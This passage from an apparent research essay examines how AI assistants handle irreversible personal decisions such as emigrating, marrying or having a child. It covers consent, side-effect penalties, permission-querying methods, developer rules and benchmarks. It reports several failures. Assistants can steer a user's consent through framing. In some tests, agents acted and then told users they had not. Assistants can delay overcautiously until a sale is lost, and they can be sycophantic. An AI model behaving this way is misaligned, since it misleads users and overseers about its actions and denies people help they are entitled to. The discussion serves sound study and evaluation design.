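An assistant that needs a person's consent has a reason to try to get it. Kanwal and Tran point out that how someone asks about a preference helps form it. In research by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people were more favourable to a medical treatment when they heard its survival rate than when they heard its death rate, although the odds were the same. An assistant could likewise influence the emigrant's answer by choosing between "Do you want to complete your move?" and "Do you want to give up your right to live here?"

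Designers can keep the agent from wording the confirmation itself. In *Authorization Closure Graph*, a separate component writes the confirmation from the proposed action and the current facts. Designers can also set up the AI's reward so that it gains nothing from the person agreeing, as Farquhar and colleagues proposed for delicate matters such as people's beliefs.

Neither measure corrects months of one-sided conversation. By the time the woman is asked the neutral question, she may sincerely want to go. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that making a choice changes people's preferences most when those preferences were initially weak or uncertain. Agreeing to a few small steps may therefore make an undecided user more attached to the plan. Judging whether her final decision is voluntary requires separating honest persuasion from manipulation, and nobody has managed that without a judgement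 about values, so authorisation cannot fully protect against engineered consent.

### Consent to becoming someone else

Informed consent doesn't usually require knowing what the outcome will be like to live with. A patient can agree to lose a leg without knowing what life without it is like, provided she understands what the surgeon will do, what usually follows, and that the loss is permanent. A couple can know the same sort of things about having a child, including that it may change what they care about. If Paul is right that nobody can know beforehand what parenthood will be like for them, a standard that required this knowledge would prevent anyone from authorising a first child.

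A harder question is whether people can authorise a life for a later self with different values. A woman who chooses the treatment may see that decision differently once she is a mother. An assistant that declines to book it doesn't avoid this difficulty, because refusing also helps determine how her later self will live, and nobody has authorised that life. When both choices constrain the later self, the person's present decision seems a better guide than the AI's caution.

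This reply is weaker when someone wants to give up the power to decide later, which is what worried Mill about irrevocable contracts. Suppose a wife tells her assistant never to help her divorce, then asks it for help ten years later. If the assistant always follows her latest decision, she can never bind herself through it, though she may have wanted to be bound. If it follows her first decision, it may keep her in a marriage that has become dangerous. Authorisation can't settle which decision to follow because she made both. Her safety is a good reason to follow the later one, but that reason doesn't come from authorisation.

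### The people who did not choose

The emigrant's father will lose her weekly visits. If she takes her six-year-old daughter with her, the girl will lose her friends and perhaps a language. If the assistant needed authorisation from everyone affected, the father could block the move by refusing, but if it needed only the emigrant's, it would give his loss no weight.

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest a cautious way to combine people's ratings of how large a change is, which is to use the highest. If the emigrant rates her departure at 2 out of 10 and her father rates it at 9, the AI uses 9. That makes sense for an action that could harm millions of people, but in a family it gives the most upset relative almost a veto.

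A better reply is that a decision can affect people without giving them authority over it. The daughter owes her father consideration, and perhaps help when he is old, but he has no right to decide where she lives. The assistant can remind her of him, but it doesn't need his permission to help her. The six-year-old's parents decide for her within legal limits, and the assistant should check whether another parent must agree.

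This standard works only if people already agree on who may decide what, and families and legal systems disagree about that. It also leaves out the child the couple are planning, the person the birth affects most, because nobody can ask her whether she wants to be born. The parents' decision may be enough for the assistant to book the appointment, but any argument for that must come from an account of what parents owe their children.

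### Losses that nobody chose

A series of authorised steps can add up to something that nobody authorised. The emigrant might agree to sell her car in April, close her bank account in May and give up her flat in June, while still thinking of the move as a trial. By July she may have no practical way back, although she never decided to leave for good. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a remedy for software agents, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which records earlier steps and shows the user what the next one would complete. When the ledger could block actions, it sharply reduced the number of unsafe effects. With something like it, the assistant could warn the emigrant that giving up the flat would remove her last easy way to return.

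The remedy doesn't cover losses that many people cause together. Suppose a village school has 40 pupils, needs 30 to stay open, and loses one whenever a family leaves. It can stay open after ten families leave, but must close when an eleventh does. Each family has authorised its own move, but none has decided to close the school.

A penalty on lost reachability doesn't help much here either. If no new families are coming, the school can still stay open after the first ten families leave, so the assistant that helps the eleventh receives the whole penalty for closing it. A developer whose assistant serves the entire village could count the departures together, but would then have to decide which families may go. The village should probably decide through its own politics whether to save the school, for example by paying for a smaller one. Leaving the decision to the village still means accepting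 that individual authorisation can't protect what people hold in common.

### The case for keeping reversibility

Reversibility is most useful when it is doubtful that the person authorised the change. If the assistant misled the emigrant but she still has her permit, she can go home when she finds out. If the robot puts the cup in a box instead of the rubbish, the owner can decide about it on Sunday. Until something irreversible happens, people can still make a decision or change a bad one. So even a designer who cares only about authorisation has a strong reason to make reversibility the default when nobody has asked the person.

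Protecting reversibility also requires little knowledge. The robot has to predict that it couldn't get the cup back, but it doesn't need to know about the grandmother. That is why the penalties kept a robot from breaking the far-away vase that the preference-learning robot broke. An engineer can also roughly test reversibility by letting the robot tidy a room and then trying to put everything back, but there is no comparable test of whether a frightened woman meant it when she said yes.

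These advantages are considerable, but they don't help justify objecting to the free wedding. The couple have already decided, so the assistant doesn't need a default for undecided cases. Delaying the wedding would protect their chance to reconsider, but it would interfere with the decision they have made.

### Whether impact can be neutral about values

Measuring reversibility requires some knowledge of what people value, and researchers have debated how much. Krakovna conceded on AXRP that a useful measure of impact probably can't ignore human values, and she credited the point to Rohin Shah, who worked on the battery and vase experiments.

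Suppose people had cared above all that no machine should ever beat a human at the board game Go. A program that won at Go would then be a catastrophe, and a measure that prevents every catastrophe, whatever people value, would have to forbid it. Someone could invent a similar value for nearly any task, so the measure would forbid nearly everything. To allow useful work, it has to include the information that people can live with losing at Go.

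A defender can answer that people who lose at Go can still pursue almost all their other goals and switch the program off, whereas a real catastrophe would destroy their ability to do much of anything. That answer is good for human extinction, but it fails for things that a single event can spoil forever, such as the grandmother's cup.

Values also enter through the choice of what to measure. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant under a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. It would release one tonne of poison rather than five tonnes of oxygen. Changing the size of the penalty doesn't help, because a high penalty shuts the plant down and a lower one may still let the poison out. Naiff and Goel repeat a more extreme example, in which an AI calculates that its actions have put the Earth slightly off balance, which will significantly change the planets' orbits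 within a billion years. By mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison.

Krakovna replied that a measure of impact doesn't have to be neutral, because building some preferences into it may still take less knowledge than teaching an AI everything people value. She was not certain of this, but Naiff and Goel give some reasons to believe it. An AI can err on the side of caution, since overestimating an impact only makes it somewhat less useful. It can rely on rough signs of impact, because an action that made the moon disappear, for example, would surely affect something people care about. People also agree more about which changes are big than about which are good, so Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland a major event.

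All these reasons are persuasive for catastrophes but much weaker for life choices. Too much caution hurts a couple whose wedding the assistant won't book. The rough signs mislead here, because marriage, birth and emigration are all big changes that people often want. People also disagree about how big such changes are, as the emigrant and her father do. So Krakovna's hope is reasonable for an AI that must not wreck the world, but an assistant that handles people's private affairs will need to know more about them.

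### Asking which changes are allowed

An AI can get much of this knowledge by asking. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, divide the features of the world into free features, which the AI may change, locked features, which it must not change, and unknown features, which it doesn't know whether it may change. The AI treats every unknown feature as locked until the user says otherwise.

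This fits the emigrant's request well. Suppose the relevant features are her permit, flat, job and photographs. By asking the assistant to give up the first three, she has made them free. The photographs are still unknown, so the assistant can't wipe the laptop that holds them. The designer doesn't need a penalty to get this result. Relative reachability also discouraged wiping the laptop, but it imposed a penalty of 1/2 for surrendering the permit, which she had asked the assistant to do.

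A user won't answer questions about everything. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a robot has to turn off a switch across a room. The fastest route crosses a clean carpet, and others require it to move a box or open a door. The robot first works out which features it could ever have reason to change, and ignores the rest. It then chooses the questions that minimize the worst possible missed opportunity, a rule called minimax regret.

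Suppose the robot can ask only one question. Permission to cross the carpet would save five steps, and permission to move the box would save three. If it asks about the carpet, at worst the answer is no when it could have moved the box, and it wastes three steps. If it asks about the box, it could waste five, so it asks about the carpet. In simulations with ten carpets placed at random, this method outperformed simpler ones by the most when the robot could ask about four features and had ten worth asking about.

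Users can also give an intermediate answer, that a feature is "revertible", which means the robot may change it as long as it restores it by the end. For example, the robot may open a door but must then close it. This seems better than a general penalty on irreversible change, because the user can require reversibility for the door without imposing it on everything else.

*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), by the same researchers, covers cases where the AI has no permitted plan at the start. The AI asks for permissions until it finds a permitted plan or proves that none exists, in which case it stops and tells the user. In the paper's example, both possible plans need permission for feature 1, and each also needs either feature 2 or feature 3. The chance of permission is 50 per cent for feature 1 and 60 per cent for each of the others. If the robot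 starts with feature 1, it needs 1.7 questions on average, because a no rules out both plans. If it asks first about the features most likely to be permitted, it needs 2.24. If every version of the emigrant's plan depends on losing her permit, an assistant could save her some trouble in the same way by first asking whether she is willing to lose it.

Later methods vary how the AI asks. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, let a robot choose between several kinds of feedback, such as approval of an action, a correction, or a choice between two actions. The robot asks where it has most to learn and takes into account how much effort each kind requires. People can also make small changes to the surroundings so that the AI does less damage, as Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) propose in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment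 Shaping*. For example, the owner could move the grandmother's cup to another shelf before the robot starts.

All this depends on good questions and honest answers. Zhang and colleagues assume that the robot already has a suitable list of features and that the user understands it. If the list describes the cupboard's contents as "clutter", the owner may give permission to clear it without thinking of the cup. Anand and Saisubramanian assume that any feedback is accurate, but people can't be relied on to give accurate feedback when they are under threat, and they may not when they face too many questions. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes how repeated prompts lead people to click "Allow" by reflex or to grant broader permission than they intended.

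Lindner and colleagues suggest using the old penalties to decide when the AI should ask. The designer can have the AI consult someone when a penalty is high, instead of subtracting the penalty from its reward. The wedding and the discarded cup would both still prompt a question, but the couple could answer yes and the owner could answer no.

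## How an AI assistant should handle a request it cannot undo

To ask before taking an irreversible step, an assistant has to recognise that the step is irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi use their five classes for this. The highest class includes every message to outsiders, even if the sender can delete it later, and any action the software doesn't recognise. *Revisable by Design* uses four classes. One covers actions that change nothing, such as reading a file. Creating a file is reversible because someone can delete it. Booking a ticket is compensable if the traveller can cancel for a fee. A settled payment is irreversible.

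This sorting doesn't seem to spare users many interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary work and found that their software would have asked for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. With a cruder rule that only separates reading from changing, it would have asked 1,895 times.

*POLAR* scores a sequence of steps by the one that is hardest to undo, and blocks any sequence that scores below 0.8 out of 1. With airline bookings, this raised the average task score of four of six models by 0.11 to 0.18. In retail, where the customer's intent matters most, it lowered the score for five of the six, in one case from 0.38 to 0.17. The tests can't show why, but one would expect this from a gate that does not check whether the customer meant the request. It would also block the emigrant's resignation letter, even if she had clearly asked to send it, because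 the letter goes to someone outside the system.

### Errors and choices

Schemes that classify actions by whether they can be undone are built for deleted files, cancelled bookings and sent payments. The permanence of a deletion matters mainly because the deletion might be a mistake. A designer who applies the same classes to people's lives has to distinguish irreversible mistakes, which people would reject once they noticed them, from irreversible changes they intend to make.

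Suppose the emigrant has both a residence permit and a parking permit. She sells her car and asks the assistant to cancel "my permit", and the assistant makes an irreversible error by cancelling her residence permit. If she had made the same request because she was leaving for good, the same cancellation would have carried out an irreversible choice. The two actions score the same on all of these scales, as do the free and the coerced wedding. Waghmare and Sufi accept this limit and don't offer reversibility as a replacement for authorisation.

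### Whether agents stop in time

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can tell when not to act, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The tasks in a pair differ in one detail, such as a missing fact or a broken tool, so that the agent should carry out one and refuse or ask about the other. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0, and one that acts at random scores at most 25 per cent on average.

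The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5 per cent of the pairs. On average, the models did the right thing in 80.6 per cent of the tasks they should have carried out, but in only 59.1 per cent of those where they should have held back. In the latter group, they refused about as often when the task would have changed something (63 per cent) as when it only required a report (62 per cent).

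Some models noticed the problem too late. When a user asked to cancel a flight and rebook, seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. An agent would make the same mistake if it sold the emigrant's home and then discovered a problem with her visa. In 2.6 per cent of the runs that called for restraint, agents took the action and then told the user that they had not taken it.

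Newer models do better in at least one kind of test. In one task from *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation. The agent's search shows one reservation but reports that two match. Thirty-six older agents went ahead anyway in 54 per cent of runs across this and 15 similar tasks, and in 20 per cent when the search displayed both records. The newest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6, never went ahead in either case. These models did act in 93 to 100 per cent of runs when the search returned one record and gave no sign of another.

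Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this. If everything the agent may read is the same in two situations, it will act equally often in both until it asks the user something. This applies to life choices because a woman who wants to give up her permit may have exactly the same file as one who has misread the form, and even a better model couldn't tell them apart from the file alone.

### What the developers tell their models

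The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, used to treat irreversibility mostly as a problem of accidents. OpenAI (2025) told the model to take extra care with steps that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. It also gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files on it.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. According to the company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models now need good judgment for situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to what people intend. One of the new version's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

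*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can mention this and help the user think it over, but it must not treat its forecast of what they would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". An assistant that follows this can tell the emigrant that she may come to miss her father, but it can't use that prediction as a reason to hold back her letter.

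OpenAI moved the section on controlling side effects from a level that nobody can override to one that users can override. Mowshowitz regrets this. The change suits users who want a permanent result, but it also lets careless users switch off a useful check more easily.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it guides its model Claude mainly through good judgment, although clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot. It asks Claude to respect people's right to decide matters within their own purview and to be especially cautious before destructive actions, because that is when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile.

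The emigrant needs the assistant to use judgment in working out what she meant, but she also needs it to follow a rule about when to stop asking questions, so she knows when they will end.

### A procedure, worked through for the emigrant

In this version of the example, the emigrant owns her flat jointly with her husband. On 1 March she asks her assistant to submit her resignation, sell the flat and give up her residence permit. She has to give two months' notice, and her job abroad starts on 1 June. A buyer's offer on the flat expires on 15 March.

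| Request | Whose decision | What she can't take back | What lapses if she waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resign | Hers | The job, unless her employer agrees to keep her | The job abroad, if she gives notice after 31 March |
| Sell the flat | Hers and her husband's | The flat, once they have signed a binding contract | The buyer's offer, on 15 March |
| Give up the permit | Hers | The right to live in the country, unless the authorities grant it again | Nothing |

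**The assistant should check whose decision it is.** The resignation and the permit are hers to decide, but the flat isn't hers alone. The assistant can usually learn this from a deed or a contract. It should check however certain she is, because her certainty can't replace another owner's consent. But involving other people can give them too much power. If the assistant wrote to her husband about the whole plan, it could let him block her from leaving her job, or reveal the plan to him when she is trying to leave him. The assistant should tell her that the sale needs his signature and let her get it.

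**The assistant should check that the instruction is what she meant.** A useful standard from Zhao and colleagues is that an agent must confirm each assumption behind an action, settle it by asking the user, or disclose it while the action can still be undone. So the assistant should look up what it can and ask about the rest. It can find the signed contract for the job abroad in her email, but it has to ask which permit she means if her message doesn't say.

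It also helps if the user says what her request depends on. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, users asked an agent to delete a folder or close an account that wasn't empty. Among 27 older agents that usually acted when it was safe, the share of runs in which they went ahead fell from 67 to 28 per cent when the user said it was empty, because more of them then checked. When the folder or account really was empty, saying so raised the share from 83 to 95 per cent, so the statement reduced both kinds of error. But a user's false assurance that only one reservation existed made agents more likely to cancel the wrong one, so the assistant has to check such statements.

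This step can turn into an interrogation. The assistant can ask whether she has a visa, because her plan depends on it, but whether she has good reasons for leaving is her own business. The assistant also shouldn't guess at details. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes agents that fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. That works for the layout of a letter, but not for the last day of her employment.

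**The assistant should state plainly what she can't undo and what will lapse if she waits.** The last two columns of the table show roughly what she needs to see. Most confirmation screens show only what can't be undone, which makes delay look harmless. With both, she would learn that the flat is urgent and the permit isn't, and she might decide to keep the permit for a few months. She might also have reasons to give it up at once, and then the assistant should do it.

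Telling a user what she would lose by making an irreversible choice will influence her to some extent. A long list of losses can read like advice not to go ahead, and the assistant may be wrong about the law. It should keep the list short, say where each item comes from, and admit what it isn't sure of.

**The assistant should ask for confirmation a fixed number of times.** The earlier calculation favoured a single confirmation, assuming that people slip one time in ten. Each of her three requests should get a separate confirmation, since she may be sure about the job and less sure about the permit. The confirmation also has to be about the act itself. One optional setting in POLAR searches the user's recent messages for a word of consent and goes ahead if it finds one. With a setting like that, a "yes" about the estate agent's valuation could count as agreement to surrender the permit.

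A fixed number of confirmations doesn't suit everyone. One confirmation won't help somebody who clicks without reading, or somebody whose family is in the room pressuring her. If the assistant has specific evidence of pressure or confusion, it should act on it, for instance by offering to talk in private, instead of adding another confirmation for everyone. People who know they are impulsive could choose a longer waiting period in advance. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents for which users can set custom rules, and a waiting period could be one of them.

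**An assistant can act but leave irreversible steps as late as deadlines allow.** *Revisable by Design* is about users who change their minds while an agent is working. If the agent has already taken an irreversible step that conflicts with the new instructions, no planning method can satisfy them in full, so the paper suggests putting such steps off. When a revision arrives, its method goes back to just before the first conflicting step and keeps the work done up to then. In tests with DeepSeek-V3, the method gave results about as good as starting again and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps.

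For the emigrant, that means checking the visa and the new contract first, completing the sale agreement before 15 March once her husband has signed, resigning before the end of the month, and filing the permit form last. If she writes on 20 March that she wants to keep the permit, she has lost nothing. An assistant can use delay as a polite way of never acting, so it needs a date for each step, which she can see and change.

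The assistant should tell her that same day that her employer has received the letter. A prompt report is most useful while she can still withdraw something, but even after that it lets her act quickly, for example by phoning her manager. Designers probably shouldn't leave this to the model. Zhao and colleagues found that giving 13 older agents a way to undo their actions made them bolder but no more open with users. Of the 12 that acted even though a second record matched, 11 told the user about it in no more than half of those runs.

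The assistant should report what it did without asking whether the user is still happy with the decision, because asking that would start the confirmation again.

### Failing her by delay

Everyone would recognise the surrendered residence permit in the parking example as an error. Too much caution is also a failure, but it is much harder to see in a log. Suppose the assistant suggests on 3 March that the user wait a day before deciding on the sale. On 8 March it asks whether she has discussed it with her father, and on 14 March it asks her to confirm again as a precaution. By the time she answers two days later, the buyer has withdrawn.

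None of these messages is unreasonable, and the assistant has taken no irreversible action. It would get a perfect score on a safety test that counted only harmful actions. But she has lost the sale, and perhaps the money she needed for the move, because of a delay she didn't choose.

Each failure also makes the other more likely. A user who has lost a buyer this way may tell the assistant to stop asking about anything, and then the assistant will have no chance to catch the next misreading.

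### When she asks for advice

The procedure assumes that she has decided. If she asks whether she should emigrate, the assistant doesn't need her authorisation to answer, because it isn't about to change anything. It can disagree with her, and a frank answer may be the most useful help it can give. But its opinion should not change the procedure. If it thinks the move is a mistake, it can say so once, and should then ask her to confirm exactly as often as it would for a move it approved of.

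Two tendencies found in language models could distort such advice. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave the same moral dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of Americans. The models had a stronger preference for doing nothing than the people did. Most models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip with the wording of the question. The same happened with everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. The researchers think both tendencies probably come from the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

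A model that penalizes irreversible change might advise a person against emigrating, and also against staying if she asks about that instead. Each answer would look prudent. Advice that consistently favours inaction would also look prudent when a couple asks whether to have a child, but it would encourage them to delay until they were too old to have one.

The other tendency is to agree with the user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than humans did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating somebody. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who dealt with an agreeable model became surer they were right and less willing to repair the relationship in question. They also trusted that model more and rated its answers higher.

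This matters for marriage because each spouse may have their own assistant. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a related test by some of the same researchers, gave models both sides of moral conflicts, one side at a time. In 48 per cent of cases, both people got the answer that they weren't in the wrong. Two spouses who got such answers could each become convinced that the other should apologise, and they might separate even though neither wanted to at first.

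These studies used models that are now more than a year old, and they asked about moral dilemmas and quarrels, not about marrying or emigrating. It isn't clear which tendency would be stronger in a conversation about moving abroad. The model might be cautious while she is undecided and encouraging as soon as she leans one way. An early passing remark would then influence the advice far too much. The assistant's agreement is also a problem for the procedure, because some of her certainty may have come from the assistant by the time she confirms.

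### Measuring both errors

An evaluator could adapt the paired design of Liu and colleagues to life choices. Both tasks in a pair would include the same request to give up a permit. In one, the simulated user is emigrating and means her residence permit, which she must surrender by a deadline. In the other, she has sold her car and means her parking permit. The assistant passes if it surrenders the residence permit on time in the first case and leaves it alone in the second. The simulated user must be able to answer questions, since asking is often the only way to tell the cases apart. The evaluator should count the questions and check whether the assistant's final report is true.

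Error rates for mistaken and genuine requests have to be kept separate, because genuine requests are probably far more common. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 irreversible requests are mistakes, and an assistant makes errors at the average rates that Liu and colleagues found. It would mishandle about 8 of the 20 mistaken requests and about 190 of the 980 genuine ones. A single accuracy figure of 80 per cent would hide both numbers. The 8 errors on mistaken requests may be permanent. The 190 errors on genuine requests matter less if people can ask again, so it is worth recording how many of those people missed a deadline.

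An evaluator could also test whether the assistant is biased towards the life a person already has. Declining a job abroad can be as final as resigning from one at home. One user could ask the assistant to send a resignation and another could ask it to decline an offer, with equally clear instructions, and the evaluator could compare how many questions the assistant asks each of them. If it asks the user who is resigning three questions and the other user none, it is favouring the status quo over the user's decision.

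Testing an assistant's advice also requires mirrored questions. An evaluator can ask both whether to go and whether to stay, describe a marriage from each spouse's side, and change only the sentence that says which way the person is leaning. Good advice may well change when the facts do, but it shouldn't change because of who is asking or whether the question is worded positively or negatively.
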